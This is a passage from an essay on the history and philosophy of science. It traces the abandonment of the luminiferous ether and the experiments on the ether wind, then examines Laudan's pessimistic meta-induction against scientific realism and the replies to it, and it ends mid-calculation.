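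Einstein had not disproved the ether. Hermbstädt collected the oxygen that phlogiston chemists said was not there, and Joule measured heat that an indestructible fluid could not have supplied, but no measurement counts against the corrected version of Lorentz's ether in this way. The objection to it is that Lorentz had to assume that every force in nature, including those not yet discovered, changes with motion in exactly the way that makes the ether undetectable. Einstein's theory does not need this assumption. Lorentz said in 1913 that choosing between the theories was a matter of taste, but this seems too generous to his own, since it leaves such a large coincidence unexplained. Physicists had inferred the ether because it seemed to be the best explanation of light, and they gave it up when Einstein's theory seemed to explain the evidence better.

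### Einstein's later use of the word

In 1920 Einstein wrote a lecture for Leiden, where Lorentz had long taught, and it appeared in English in 1922 as *Ether and the Theory of Relativity*. He joked that immobility was the only mechanical property Lorentz had left the ether, and said that special relativity had taken that away too. But he had come to think that physicists could accept special relativity and still believe in an ether, as long as they did not describe it as moving or at rest.

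To make sense of this, he asked his audience to imagine waves on water. We can watch the shape of the surface change, or put small floats on the water to track how its parts move. If floats were impossible in principle and we could observe only the changing shape, we would have no reason to think water consists of moving particles, though we could still call it a medium.

Einstein based his argument for an ether on rotation and gravity. A body spinning alone in empty space behaves differently from one that isn't spinning, so space seems to have a physical influence of its own. Newton had treated space as real for this reason, and Einstein remarked that Newton might as well have called it ether. In Einstein's general theory of relativity, published in 1915, matter affects the geometry of space and time, and ten quantities at each point describe that geometry and the gravitational field. Einstein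 concluded that space has physical qualities and that "in this sense, therefore, there exists an ether".

People who quote Einstein's Leiden lecture as evidence that he brought back the luminiferous ether are mistaken. Unlike the ether of Fresnel or Maxwell, the gravitational ether he described has no parts that anyone could follow through time, and light is not a vibration of it. Einstein said that light's electromagnetic field seemed to be only loosely connected with the gravitational ether, and that one could easily imagine a region of space with no electromagnetic field. *On the Ether* (Einstein, 1924) begins by setting aside the material ether of the wave theory, which obeys Newton's mechanics.

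### Miller's ether wind

The American physicist Dayton Miller claimed for years to have detected the ether wind. Between 1902 and 1904 he and Morley had worked on an interferometer with effective arms of 32 metres and found nothing beyond experimental error. Michelson and Morley had suggested in 1887 that even if the Earth carried the ether along at ground level, the ether might still move past a mountain top, and that walls might block this motion. In the 1920s Miller took his instrument up Mount Wilson in California and put it in a hut with thin canvas walls.

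An ether wind of 30 kilometres a second should have shifted the pattern in Miller's interferometer by 1.12 fringes. He found shifts of less than a tenth of a fringe, but they seemed to recur regularly, and he interpreted them as a wind of about 10 kilometres a second. He thought the earth was dragging part of the ether. Michelson, Lorentz and others took his results seriously enough to discuss them at a conference, and agreed that somebody should check them.

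Lorentz and Hans Thirring noticed a problem in Miller's results. As the earth rotates, the compass direction of an ether wind from space should change over the day in a predictable way. The direction Miller measured did change during the day, but in one set of observations it swung back and forth around a line from north-west to south-east. Something in or near the hut could explain that more easily than a wind from space.

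Other experimenters did not find the ether wind that Miller had reported. Kennedy took a more sensitive instrument to Mount Wilson in 1926 and found only about a tenth of Miller's drift, with no seasonal change. In 1930 Georg Joos photographed the fringes of an interferometer with 21-metre arms made of quartz, which hardly expands when warmed. He could detect a shift of a thousandth of a fringe, and he showed that any wind could be no faster than 1.5 kilometres a second.

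In 1955 Robert Shankland and colleagues reanalyzed Miller's records and attributed much of his signal to temperature differences in the hut. Thomas Roberts found another cause in 2006. Miller's fringes drifted as he turned the instrument, and he corrected for this by subtracting a steady drift and averaging over many turns. But real drift isn't steady, and the remainder can look like a smooth wave even if there is no ether wind. When Roberts calculated the errors by modern methods, Miller's signal was not statistically significant. Michelson and Morley had used a similar correction, but they claimed only that the shift was much smaller than expected, which noisy readings can support more safely.

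Modern versions of the experiment use resonators instead of interference fringes. Light bouncing between two mirrors resonates only if a whole number of half-wavelengths fits between them, so the resonant frequency depends on the speed of light along that line. *Rotating optical cavity experiment testing Lorentz invariance at the $10^{-17}$ level* (Herrmann, 2010) reported a year of data from rotating optical resonators, in which the speed of light differed between directions by no more than about one part in $10^{17}$. The stationary ether theory of 1887 predicted a difference some 500 million times larger, about five parts in a billion. If matter did not contract, the new limit would allow an ether wind of only about 1.3 metres a second, which is walking pace. *Direct Terrestrial Test of Lorentz Symmetry in Electrodynamics to 10$^{-18}$* (2014) used microwave resonators and lowered the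 limit to about one part in $10^{18}$.

These experiments rule out the ether wind that Miller reported and the ether that Michelson expected to detect. They are not evidence against Lorentz's ether, because his theory predicts a null result at any precision. Physicists now do them mainly to look for small departures from relativity, which some theories of quantum gravity allow.

### How long the belief lasted

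Most physicists still believed in the ether for about twenty years after 1887, and some never gave it up. The null result was only one difficulty for a theory with many successes. Hertz's experiments with radio waves, begun the same year, seemed to confirm the ether. Lorentz's theory soon accounted for the null result and also explained how a magnet alters the light that atoms emit, work for which he shared the 1902 Nobel Prize in Physics. Until 1905, nobody had offered an equally complete theory without an ether. It was reasonable to believe in the ether during those years, although the growing list of special hypotheses was a good reason to be less confident than Maxwell and Thomson had been.

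Maxwell's argument also remained persuasive. In 1900 Poincaré still held that some material agency must support starlight on its way to the earth.

Einstein's theory won wide acceptance within a few years, helped by Hermann Minkowski, who in 1908 gave it a simple geometrical form that combined space and time into a four-dimensional whole. Older physicists were slower to change. Lorentz maintained until his death that clocks at rest in the ether show the true time. Michelson never really came to terms with his own result. Miller (1933) was still publishing on the ether wind nearly half a century after the Cleveland experiment, and wrote that the hypothesis of an ether at rest in space "has always been in doubt".

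Poincaré wrote in 1889 that it hardly mattered whether the ether existed, and that one day people would no doubt throw it aside as useless. In 1912, the year he died, he was still describing light as vibrations of the ether.

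## Laudan's argument from successful theories that were false

While Poincaré was predicting that people would discard the ether, a debate was under way in France about whether any scientific theory lasts. In 1893 the novelist Leo Tolstoy wrote that every year brings discoveries which even their promoters later admit were mistakes, and he expected some of the science of his own day to prove mistaken too. Two years later the critic Ferdinand Brunetière declared science at least partly bankrupt. The physiologist Charles Richet replied with an example of a pessimistic prediction that proved wrong. Two researchers had written in 1823 that nobody would ever isolate the colouring matter of blood, and others did so within about forty years. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the dispute ended early in the twentieth century, when the leading physicists who had doubted atoms came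 to accept them.

Putnam revived the worry in 1978. In a passage that *Reference Failure and Scientific Realism* (2010) quotes, he imagined that each generation of scientists finds that the entities earlier generations believed in never existed. If no term that scientists used more than fifty years ago referred to anything, then presumably no term they use now does either, except perhaps terms for things we can observe. This is a "meta-induction" because it generalises about theories rather than about things like swans or metals. Putnam thought the conclusion would be disastrous, but he didn't accept the premise. He wanted an account of reference on which "electron" and "gene" had always referred to real things, which would make the premise false.

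Three years later Laudan supplied historical cases that were much harder to dismiss.

### The realism that Laudan attacked

Laudan called his target convergent realism. It combines scientific realism and the no-miracles argument with the claims that newer theories are closer to the truth than older ones, preserve the older theories' laws and entities, and explain why those theories worked. Laudan admitted that probably no single realist accepted all of this, but Putnam and Boyd came close.

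He then picked out four claims that connect reference with success:

1. Theories in the mature sciences are successful.
2. A theory whose central terms refer will be successful.
3. If a theory is successful, we can reasonably infer that its central terms refer.
4. The central terms of theories in the mature sciences all refer.

Realists need all four claims because they infer from the success of physics that electrons exist, and then use the existence of electrons to explain that success. Laudan accepted only the claim that mature sciences are successful.

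### Theories that referred and failed

A theory can be about real things and still be unsuccessful. Laudan gives historical examples that able scientists believed. Atoms exist, but the atomic chemistry of the eighteenth century was so unsuccessful that most chemists abandoned it and instead studied which substances combine most readily. The English chemist William Prout proposed that the atoms of heavier elements are built from hydrogen atoms, and for most of the nineteenth century measurements seemed to refute him. Alfred Wegener's theory that continents move was unsuccessful for some thirty years, until geologists modified it heavily and adopted it in the 1960s.

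A realist could say that theories whose central terms refer to real things are usually successful. Laudan replied that the exceptions are too common. People speculated about atoms for two thousand years before anyone had an atomic theory that worked. The wave theory of light and the theory that heat is motion also went through many unsuccessful versions.

The philosopher Richard Burian suggested to Laudan that realists could drop the claim that theories whose terms refer will be successful, and keep only the inference from success to reference. Laudan objected that reference would then no longer explain success, since many theories whose terms refer are unsuccessful. This objection is weak, because reference could be one of several things a theory needs to succeed, along with roughly correct claims about what its terms refer to. Oxygen likewise helps to explain a fire, although most of the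 world's oxygen isn't burning anything. Laudan's stronger objection is to the inference from success to reference, and it relies on theories that succeeded although their central terms referred to nothing.

### The list

Laudan began with the fluids and ethers of the 1830s and 1840s. Physicists explained the attraction between charged bodies by an electrical fluid, the conduction of heat by caloric, and reflection, refraction and polarisation by the optical ether. He thought it hard to find more successful theories in that period, and called nineteenth-century atomism "a dismal failure" by comparison. That was harsh, since Dalton's atoms explained why elements combine in fixed proportions, but atomic chemistry at the time had produced no prediction as impressive as the bright spot derived from Fresnel's theory.

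Laudan then gave a longer list of theories that he said had been successful and well confirmed, but whose central terms we now believe referred to nothing that exists.

| Theory | What it claimed |
|---|---|
| Crystalline spheres | Transparent spheres carry the heavenly bodies |
| Humoral medicine | Health depends on the balance of four bodily fluids |
| Effluvial theory of static electricity | Electrified bodies give off a fine matter that pulls on light objects |
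| Catastrophist geology | A universal flood, identified with Noah's, shaped the earth |
| Phlogiston | Burning bodies release a substance |
| Caloric | Heat is a fluid |
| Vibratory theory of heat | Heat is a vibration |
| Vital forces in physiology | Living bodies depend on a force that other matter lacks |
| Electromagnetic ether | A medium transmits electric and magnetic forces |
| Optical ether | A medium carries light |
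| Circular inertia | Undisturbed bodies keep moving in circles |
| Spontaneous generation | Living things arise from lifeless matter |

Laudan said he could extend the list "*ad nauseam*". He also wrote that for every highly successful past theory whose terms we now think referred to real things, "one could find half a dozen" once-successful theories whose terms mostly did not.

Some entries on Laudan's list are weaker examples than others. Circular inertia is a supposed law and spontaneous generation is a supposed process, and neither requires a hidden substance. Three of the four humours (blood, phlegm and yellow bile) are real fluids, though they don't govern health as physicians believed. Laudan doesn't say which vibratory theory of heat he means. One version held that heat was a vibration of the ether, but physicists today do think that the heat in a solid consists largely of vibrating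 atoms. Laudan also lists the optical and electromagnetic ethers separately, though by the 1870s they were considered one medium.

The ratio of six to one is a guess, which Laudan introduced with "I daresay". He conceded elsewhere in the paper that a proper test would need far more historical work than he could do there. Checking the figure would first require a rule for counting theories, because Fresnel, Stokes, Maxwell and Lorentz believed in ethers with quite different properties, and it isn't obvious whether they held one false theory or four.

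Laudan added some theories whose terms did refer but which were still, in his view, nowhere near true. Geologists before the 1960s explained a great deal with theories that referred to real continents but denied that they move sideways. Another of his examples, the assumption by nineteenth-century chemists that matter is never created or destroyed, is much less damaging. Laudan says he knows of no sense in which it was close to the truth, but when hydrogen burns, less than a billionth of the mass disappears as energy. The old law is approximately true in the same way as Newton's formula for momentum.

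### Whether new theories preserve old ones

Laudan doubted Boyd's claim that scientists generally try to keep old laws as limiting cases of new ones. He knew of nobody who had criticised the wave theory of light for abandoning the mechanisms of the particle theory, and most geologists did not complain that Darwin had dropped Lamarck's mechanisms of evolution.

He also argued that a theory cannot be a limiting case of another theory that denies its entities exist. Some laws of classical mechanics follow from relativity at low speeds. But Maxwell calculated a density for the ether, and relativity gives no such density at any speed because it contains no ether. Physicists who call the old theory a limiting case usually mean that some of its equations can be derived from the new theory as a limit. Laudan thought this should not satisfy a realist, who claims that the old theory was approximately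 true about what exists.

### A prediction or a missing warrant

Philosophers disagree about what Laudan's cases are meant to establish. Many read them as evidence that, because most successful past theories were false, today's successful theories are probably false too. Putnam's argument has this form, and a ratio of six to one seems to support it. Critics have answered that Laudan's cases are a poor sample and that the ratio means little unless we know how common true theories were.

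The text of the 1981 paper better fits a weaker claim, that a theory's success doesn't entitle anyone to believe in its entities. On this reading, Laudan leaves open whether electrons exist and denies only that the success of electron theory is a good enough reason to believe in them. He says in his conclusion that he has not refuted the possibility of a realist account of science, and that "all of us would like realism to be true". He mentions that a future generation may decide that our own central terms refer to nothing, but he doesn't say this is likely.

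In *Resisting the pessimistic induction*, Psillos sets out this weaker argument as a *reductio*, which assumes a claim in order to undermine it. The claim here is that our current successful theories are approximately true. If they are, then caloric and the ether do not exist, and the theories that relied on them were not approximately true. But those theories were successful, so success is not a sign of truth, and we have lost our reason to think that our current theories are approximately true.

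This version relies on present science to show that past theories were false, which is awkward if we are being asked to doubt present science. Stanford (2003), in *Pyrrhic Victories for Scientific Realism*, avoids the problem by pointing out that successful theories of the same subject have contradicted one another. For example, the caloric theory and the theory that replaced it cannot both be true, so anyone who inferred each theory's truth from its success would have been wrong at least once, whatever heat really is. A realist can answer that two conflicting theories may both be approximately true, as Newton's and Einstein's mechanics are, but this answer works less well for caloric, which either exists or doesn't.

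Oliveira (2014), in *Algumas razões para levar a sério a metaindução pessimista*, thinks that Laudan was challenging realists rather than arguing for a conclusion of his own. Realists say that success indicates truth, so Oliveira thinks they must show that successful false theories are rare. That seems right for the no-miracles argument, since realists offer it as a reason to believe.

The counterexamples Laudan needs depend on how strong a claim the realist makes. A single case would refute the claim that all successful theories are true. But most realists say only that success is a reliable sign of truth. Moti Mizrahi, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compares this with the generalisation that birds fly, which still holds even though kiwis cannot. A few odd cases would not trouble such a realist, but they might be troubled if several of the best theories in the history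 of physics were successful and false.

### Which of the theories were successful

Laudan deliberately set a low standard for success. He counted a theory as successful if it had worked in a variety of explanations, led to confirmed predictions and was broad in scope. He warned realists that a much stricter standard would leave them with little success to explain.

Psillos replies that this makes success too easy, because anybody can make a theory fit the known facts by building them into it. He requires novel predictions, though only by the looser standard. Newton's theory of gravitation passes this test because it explains the tides, which were already well known but which Newton did not use to construct it. Psillos doubts that the crystalline spheres or circular inertia pass. He has the same doubt about Georges-Louis Le Sage's explanation of gravity by a kind of ether, which Laudan mentions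 elsewhere in the paper.

Psillos also requires that a theory belong to a mature science, which in his account is one whose practitioners share enough well-established background beliefs to limit which new theories they take seriously. Humoral medicine and the effluvial theory of electricity fail this test. But he accepts that the caloric theory and nineteenth-century theories of the optical ether pass both tests, so stricter standards alone cannot defeat Laudan's argument.

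Laudan had already objected to the maturity requirement. Some realists defined a mature science as one in which new theories preserve old ones, which made it true by definition that mature sciences preserve their theories. He added that immature sciences have had successes too, and a realist who ignores those successes no longer explains why science in general succeeds. In any case, the ether theories belonged to physics, which Putnam considered mature if any science was.

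Psillos's definition of a mature science is hard to apply, though it isn't circular. He says that the study of heat was mature once scientists accepted Newtonian mechanics, the impossibility of perpetual motion and the principle that heat flows only from warm bodies to cold ones. Carnot relied on the impossibility of perpetual motion in 1824, but Clausius did not make the direction of heat flow a separate principle until 1850, when scientists were abandoning caloric. Phlogiston chemistry is even harder to classify. Priestley's reduction of lead was a novel prediction by the looser standard, but chemists who could entertain the idea of a substance with negative weight did not share many firm background beliefs.

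Later critics of realism chose their cases with these requirements in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reprints Timothy Lyons's 2002 list of thirteen theories and Peter Vickers's 2013 list of twenty cases. Phlogiston, caloric and Fresnel's ether appear on both. Most of Laudan's other examples have been replaced by cases with more impressive predictions.

One successful theory that turned out to be false is Niels Bohr's 1913 theory of the atom, in which electrons circle the nucleus in orbits of certain fixed sizes. Bohr claimed that some spectral lines astronomers had attributed to hydrogen came from helium atoms that had lost one electron. In a simple version of his theory, a certain ratio between the helium and hydrogen spectra was exactly 4, but the measured ratio was about 4.0016. Bohr then allowed for the slight motion of the nucleus and got 4.00163. Physicists no longer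 think that electrons move in such orbits.

Vickers's list also includes the Titius–Bode law, an eighteenth-century rule for the distances of the planets from the sun. If the earth's distance is 1, the rule gives

$$a = 0.4 + 0.3 \times 2^n$$

with $n$ = 0 for Venus, 1 for the earth, 2 for Mars and so on. It predicted a planet at 2.8, where astronomers found the dwarf planet Ceres at 2.77, and another at 19.6, where they found Uranus at 19.2. The next planet should have been at 38.8, but Neptune is at 30.1. Most astronomers now regard the early successes as largely luck. The case shows that a rule with no known explanation behind it can make two good novel predictions.

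The theories on these lists made better predictions, but fewer of them posited entities that don't exist. Bohr's theory was wrong about electrons and nuclei, which do exist, and the Titius–Bode law posits no unobservable entities. Lyons includes Newton's mechanics, the standard example of an approximately true theory. Such cases count against the claim that success shows a theory to be true in every respect, but they don't show that success is a poor guide to what exists.

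The example closest to the ether is Paul Dirac's prediction of the positron. In 1930 Dirac supposed that empty space is full of electrons with negative energy, spread so evenly that nobody notices them. A gap in this sea would behave like a particle with a positive charge. By 1931 he had concluded that it would be a new particle with the mass of an electron, and Carl Anderson found one in cosmic rays in 1932. The prediction was novel by the strictest standard, but it came from supposing that a substance filled all space. Physicists later found that they could do without the sea, and they generally no longer believe in it.

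### Whether "ether" and "phlogiston" named nothing

Realists can also argue that the central terms of these theories did refer. According to the causal theory of reference, a term can name the cause of certain effects even if scientists describe that cause badly. "Electricity", for example, names the cause of sparks and shocks. People who thought this cause was a fluid and people who think it is charged particles are then disagreeing about the same thing, and the later theory can be closer to the truth about it.

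Clyde Hardin and Alexander Rosenberg offered realists two replies to Laudan in *In defense of convergent realism* (1982). The first was that a theory can be approximately true even if its central terms refer to nothing. Their example was Gregor Mendel's theory of heredity. Nothing is quite like the genes that Mendel and his first followers had in mind, but his laws are close to the truth. The second was to treat a term as referring to whatever plays the causal role that scientists had assigned to its supposed referent. The electromagnetic field does much of what physicists wanted the ether to do, so Hardin and Rosenberg said that the word "ether" had "referred to the electromagnetic field all along".

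In *Realism without the Real*, Laudan (1984) replied that both proposals give up what realists wanted to defend. Hardin and Rosenberg judged Mendel's genes by the standards of modern genetics. But if a theory can succeed when its entities don't exist, the success of modern genetics is no reason to believe in its entities either, so they weren't entitled to use it as the standard. They could have answered that biologists now have direct and varied evidence about DNA that Mendel lacked. That evidence is a good reason to believe in DNA, but it applies only to genes and doesn't restore the general argument from success.

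Laudan thought that letting a term refer by its causal role was far too generous. Aristotle said that heavy bodies fall because they seek their natural place, and Descartes said that whirlpools of fine matter push them down. Newton explained the same motion by gravitational attraction. On Hardin and Rosenberg's account, Aristotle and Descartes were referring to gravity without knowing it. Laudan replied that the three men were trying to solve the same problem, but that this doesn't mean they believed in the same thing.

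The case that "ether" referred to something real is stronger than the case for Descartes's whirlpools. Maxwell's medium and the modern electromagnetic field store energy, carry transverse waves and obey largely the same equations, so they have more in common than the phenomena they were meant to explain. These similarities make it reasonable to say that "ether" referred to the field, but they don't make Maxwell right about the ether's density or rigidity.

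Stanford turns this point into a general objection. Realists want us to trust what current theories say about things we cannot observe. But if past terms referred even though the theories containing them were badly wrong, then confidence that today's terms refer gives us no reason to trust what scientists say about the things they name. A physicist in the 1870s who wanted to know what fills the space between the stars would have learned very little from being told that "ether" refers to something.

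Philip Kitcher tried to be more precise by distinguishing separate uses of the same word. When Priestley used "dephlogisticated air" to mean air without the substance that burning bodies give off, he named nothing, because there is no such substance. When he used it for the gas he had breathed, he was talking about oxygen. Similarly, Fresnel's "light wave" named nothing when he meant a vibration of ether molecules, but it named electromagnetic waves when he meant light, whatever light turns out to be.

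This account convincingly explains how Priestley could say true things about oxygen while believing in phlogiston. But as Stanford points out, it preserves a word's reference only when the speaker wasn't relying on the theory. Priestley could have noticed that the gas was pleasant to breathe without having any theory of combustion.

Psillos saw the danger of letting terms refer so easily. He requires the thing named to fit a core description, which contains only the properties it would need to play its role in the theory. Phlogiston was supposed to leave a body when the body burned, and nothing plays that role in burning, so "phlogiston" failed to refer. The ether had to carry light waves, and Psillos thinks the electromagnetic field does so. In his view, the ether's mechanical properties were not part of the core description, so physicists could be wrong about them and still refer to the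 field.

Stanford answers that nineteenth-century physicists would have rejected this division. They had considered whether anything but a mechanical medium could carry light and said that nothing else could. Given his argument from the energy of sunlight, Maxwell would have included a material substance in the core description. No such substance exists, so "ether" would then refer to nothing. Psillos can reply that Maxwell was mistaken about what his own theory needed. Maxwell probably was, but physicists needed about thirty years and a new theory to find that out.

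## Whether past failures make present theories improbable

Laudan guessed that for every successful past theory whose central terms referred to something real, there were six whose terms did not. Even if he was right, it does not follow that a successful theory today has about one chance in seven of being true, or that success is a poor sign of truth. The philosopher Peter Lewis (2001) argued in *Why the pessimistic induction is a fallacy* that realists need not dispute the historical examples, because the reasoning from them is faulty. The number of successful false theories depends partly on how many false theories there were to begin with.

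### The base-rate objection

Realists use success as a test for truth, much as doctors use a blood test for a disease. Lewis calls such a test reliable if few false theories pass it and few true theories fail it. Laudan counted only theories that had passed. We cannot tell from his count how reliable the test is unless we also know the base rate, the proportion of all theories that are true.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with invented figures. Suppose that every true theory is successful, that 5 per cent of false theories are also successful, and that only 1 theory in 50 is true. Then among 5,000 theories, 100 are true and all of them succeed. Of the 4,900 false ones, 245 succeed. The probability that a successful theory is true is therefore

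$$\frac{100}{100 + 245} \approx 0.29.$$

Suppose that 2 per cent of theories are true and that a true theory is 20 times as likely to succeed as a false one. Learning that a theory is successful then raises the probability that it is true from 2 per cent to 29 per cent. Success is therefore strong evidence of truth, even though most successful theories are false.

The same test can produce Laudan's ratio. Among 12,100 theories, let 100 be true and 12,000 false. All the true ones succeed, and so do 5 per cent of the false ones, which is 600. There are then six successful false theories for every successful true one, although the test is exactly as good as before. If the error rates stay the same, the result depends entirely on the base rate:

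| Proportion of all theories that are true | Probability that a successful theory is true |
|---|---|
| 1 in 121 | 14% |
| 1 in 50 | 29% |
| 1 in 21 | 50% |
| 1 in 2 | 95% |

A realist can therefore accept Laudan's ratio and say that true theories used to be rare. Lewis thinks they are now common, because most current theories are successful. If 90 of every 100 current theories are successful, and at most 5 per cent of the false ones are, then at least 85 of those 90 must be true.

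This is a good answer to anyone who thinks Laudan's list proves that success is an unreliable test, but it would not have helped a physicist in 1820 decide whether to believe in caloric. If only 1 theory in 121 was true at the time, the odds were six to one against any successful theory being true, even with a reliable test.

Saatsi (2005), in *On the Pessimistic Induction and Two Fallacies*, also doubts that Lewis's error rates mean anything. Calculating the proportion of false theories that succeed requires counting the false theories that failed, and nobody knows which ones to include. The count might cover only the proposals of eminent scientists, or everything a journal has ever printed. Adding 48,000 failed guesses to the example above would lower the false-positive rate from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, but there would still be six successful false theories for every successful true one.

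Saatsi adds that Lewis's defence concedes too much. Lewis explains the success of theories such as caloric by saying that when scientists try a huge number of false theories, a few will succeed. Van Fraassen explains the success of all theories in much the same way. A realist who accepts this explanation for past theories needs some reason to reject it for present ones.

### Whether anyone can know the base rate

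The no-miracles argument also lacks a base rate. The philosopher Colin Howson pointed this out in 2000, and Magnus and Callender (2004), in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, applied the objection to both sides. They imagine a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000, and a test that detects every case but also gives a positive result for 5 per cent of healthy people. About 51 people in 1,000 will test positive, and only one of them will be ill. Someone who tests positive therefore has about a 2 per cent chance of having the disease, though many people, including doctors, would guess about 95 per cent. Realists make a similar mistake if they argue that false theories rarely succeed and conclude, without a base rate, that a successful theory is probably true.

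Doctors can find the base rate of a disease because infected people eventually develop symptoms, but no later sign identifies a theory as true. Magnus and Callender also doubt that anyone could count past theories neutrally, since it isn't clear how many theories of Newtonian mechanics there have been. Sampling currently accepted theories doesn't help either. Scientists accepted them largely because they were successful, so nearly all will be successful whether or not they are true.

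Magnus and Callender conclude that philosophers should stop arguing about successful theories in general and ask about particular things, such as atoms or neutrinos, using the evidence that scientists use. Base rates are often available in such cases. When physicists looked for the W particle, which carries the weak nuclear force, they had to know how often other collisions would produce similar traces. They could estimate this from separately tested theories of those collisions.

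This is sensible advice, and it fits how chemists came to abandon phlogiston. Hermbstädt's weighings settled whether the red calx of mercury contains oxygen, without anyone needing to know how often chemists are right. But Maxwell also argued from particular evidence when he said there could be no doubt about the ether. The history of science therefore still matters, because it can show which kinds of argument from particular evidence have misled good scientists.

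Some realists reject the objection altogether. *The ‘No Miracles Argument’ Does Not Commit The Base Rate Fallacy* (2019) argues that the realist defends only well-established theories, so the proportion of true theories among all current ones is irrelevant. Henderson (2017), in *The no miracles argument and the base rate fallacy*, points out that the objection treats a theory as randomly drawn from a population, which the no-miracles argument does not do. But Dyck (2023), in *On No-Miracles and the Base-Rate Fallacy*, thinks a purely probabilistic version of the argument has poor prospects. Restricting realism to well-established theories is reasonable, but it doesn't remove the difficulty, because physicists in 1880 would have put the wave theory of light, ether included, near the top of any list of such theories.

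### Counting theories

A list of discarded theories can also mislead because a few unstable subjects could have produced most of them. Optics alone went from particles to waves in an ether, then to waves without an ether, and then to quantum theory. Saatsi explains this problem, which the philosopher Marc Lange called the turnover fallacy, with a company board of ten members. After 240 changes of membership in ten years, a new member might expect most of the board to be gone soon, even though nine members may have served throughout while the tenth seat changed hands 240 times.

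Lange's point is correct, but it does little to weaken Laudan's case, because Laudan's examples do not all come from one field with frequent theory change. As Ludwig Fahrbach (2009) notes in *How the growth of science ends theory change*, they come from physics, chemistry, astronomy and geology, among other sciences.

Moti Mizrahi objects that Laudan did not choose his theories at random. Laudan picked them because they had been successful, and they all date from before the twentieth century. In 2013 Mizrahi collected 124 theories and drew 40 at random. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 72 per cent of the 40 were accepted, 15 per cent were abandoned and 12 per cent were still under debate. Mizrahi argues that if the sample supports any generalisation, it is the optimistic one that about 72 per cent of all theories are accepted and so considered true.

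With a sample of only 40 theories, chance alone could easily move the figure of 72 per cent by 14 points in either direction. A worse problem is that Mizrahi counts accepted theories as if they were true. A philosopher who used his method in 1880 would have counted the ether, then an accepted theory, as a success for science. Pessimists expect scientists to abandon theories that they now accept, and a count of those theories cannot show whether they will. Random sampling doesn't solve this, because the problem is how Mizrahi classifies the theories he draws.

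Magnus and Callender also argue that a random sample of past theories is not enough to show that present theories are probably false. Suppose someone pours half the balls from an urn into a second urn, then draws only from the second. Even if the draws are random, they reveal what is in the first urn only if the two urns have the same mixture. Pessimists who sample past theories must likewise assume that true theories are as rare now as they used to be, which realists deny.

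### The growth of science

Fahrbach tries to show that the past on which pessimists rely is a very small part of science. The number of scientists and the number of papers they publish have doubled every 15 to 20 years for about three centuries. If the total amount of scientific work doubles every $D$ years, the fraction of it that is more than $t$ years old is

$$2^{-t/D}.$$

Einstein's paper on relativity was 104 years old when Fahrbach published his paper in 2009. If the doubling time $D$ is 20 years, the fraction of all scientific work done before Einstein's paper is $2^{-5.2}$, or about 2.7 per cent. Fahrbach says that the failures on the pessimists' lists come from the first 5 per cent. At least 80 per cent of all scientific work has taken place since 1950, and he claims that practically all of the most successful theories have been stable in that time. His examples include the atomic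 theory of matter, the theory of evolution, and the theory that viruses and bacteria cause infectious diseases.

This could change the ratio a great deal. Suppose that six in every seven successful theories from before 1950 were false, that none of the later ones were, and that the number of theories is proportional to the amount of work. If a fifth of all work came before 1950, only about 17 per cent of all successful theories would be false.

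The philosopher Brad Wray replied that scientists could have made the same argument in 1950 about the theories of the previous sixty years, and in 1890 about those of the sixty years before that. The argument was available then because, if scientific work doubles every 20 years, the latest 60 years always contain seven-eighths of all the work done so far. A physicist in 1890 could have said that the ether had survived nearly seven-eighths of all the science ever done, and that Hertz had just confirmed it. In *Pessimism, Optimism, and the Exponential Growth of Science* (2018), Wray says that realists who argue this way tacitly treat present-day science as privileged.

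Wray's reply defeats any argument from growth alone, but Fahrbach also relies on the stability of our best theories. In 1890, scientists looking back over the previous sixty years would have seen that physicists had given up caloric, and in 1950 they would have seen that physicists had given up the ether. These scientists could have defended a favourite theory in Fahrbach's way, but they could not truthfully have said that practically all their best theories had been stable. Whether we can say so now depends on which theories count as the best. Until the 1960s geologists held that continents stay in place, and Fahrbach would have to say that this view was never successful enough to count.

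It is also unclear how strongly a large amount of work supports a theory. Florian Müller, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that basic results usually take much less effort than advances in a mature field, so ten times as much work need not bring ten times as much progress. Many papers also assume a theory without testing it, so the work of a thousand chemists who assume that atoms exist may not amount to a thousand tests of that assumption.

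Fahrbach's better argument, in *Scientific Revolutions and the Explosion of Scientific Evidence*, is that both the amount and the quality of evidence have increased enormously. He thinks the best current theories have much more predictive success than any refuted theory. Michael Devitt similarly argues that scientists have become much better at finding out about unobservable things. These differences between past and present could make present theories more likely to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Wray's reasoning makes Einstein's general theory of relativity as likely to be overthrown as Aristotle's crystalline spheres were, and so ignores all the evidence for relativity.

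But even a theory that scientists never have to give up may be false. Fahrbach divides the inference from success to truth into three steps:

$$\begin{aligned}
P(\text{true} \mid \text{successful so far}) = {} & P(\text{successful forever} \mid \text{successful so far}) \\
& \times P(\text{empirically adequate} \mid \text{successful forever}) \\
& \times P(\text{true} \mid \text{empirically adequate})
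\end{aligned}$$

If each of the three steps has a probability of 90 per cent, the theory has a 73 per cent chance of being true. The growth of science supports only the first step, from success so far to success in every test that scientists will ever make. Lorentz's ether shows why the last step matters, because his corrected theory will pass every test that special relativity passes.

### Alternatives that nobody has thought of

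In 2006 Kyle Stanford proposed a different induction, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the new induction. It is based on the record of scientists rather than of theories. Scientists have repeatedly accepted a theory when their evidence supported another one just as well, but nobody thought of the other theory until later, when it replaced the first. Stanford infers that many current theories probably have equally good alternatives that nobody has thought of, and he calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives. Mill had warned that such alternatives might exist, and Stanford uses history to argue that they usually have.

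The ether is a good example of scientists overlooking the alternative that later replaced their theory. When Maxwell argued for the ether from interference, he did not seriously consider a wave that needs no substance, and no one had a worked-out theory of such a wave until 1905. Stahl similarly overlooked an alternative because he believed that air never combines with other substances. Caloric fits the pattern less well because its supporters knew the rival idea that heat is motion, although nobody had yet developed it into a competing theory.

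Stanford's induction mainly threatens arguments by elimination, in which scientists reject every explanation but one and accept the one that remains. Suppose they have thought of three theories and give each a probability of 30 per cent, leaving 10 per cent for theories that nobody has thought of. An experiment then refutes two of the three. If the evidence fits the unknown theories as well as it fits the survivor, the survivor's probability rises to

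$$\frac{0.30}{0.30 + 0.10} = 0.75,$$

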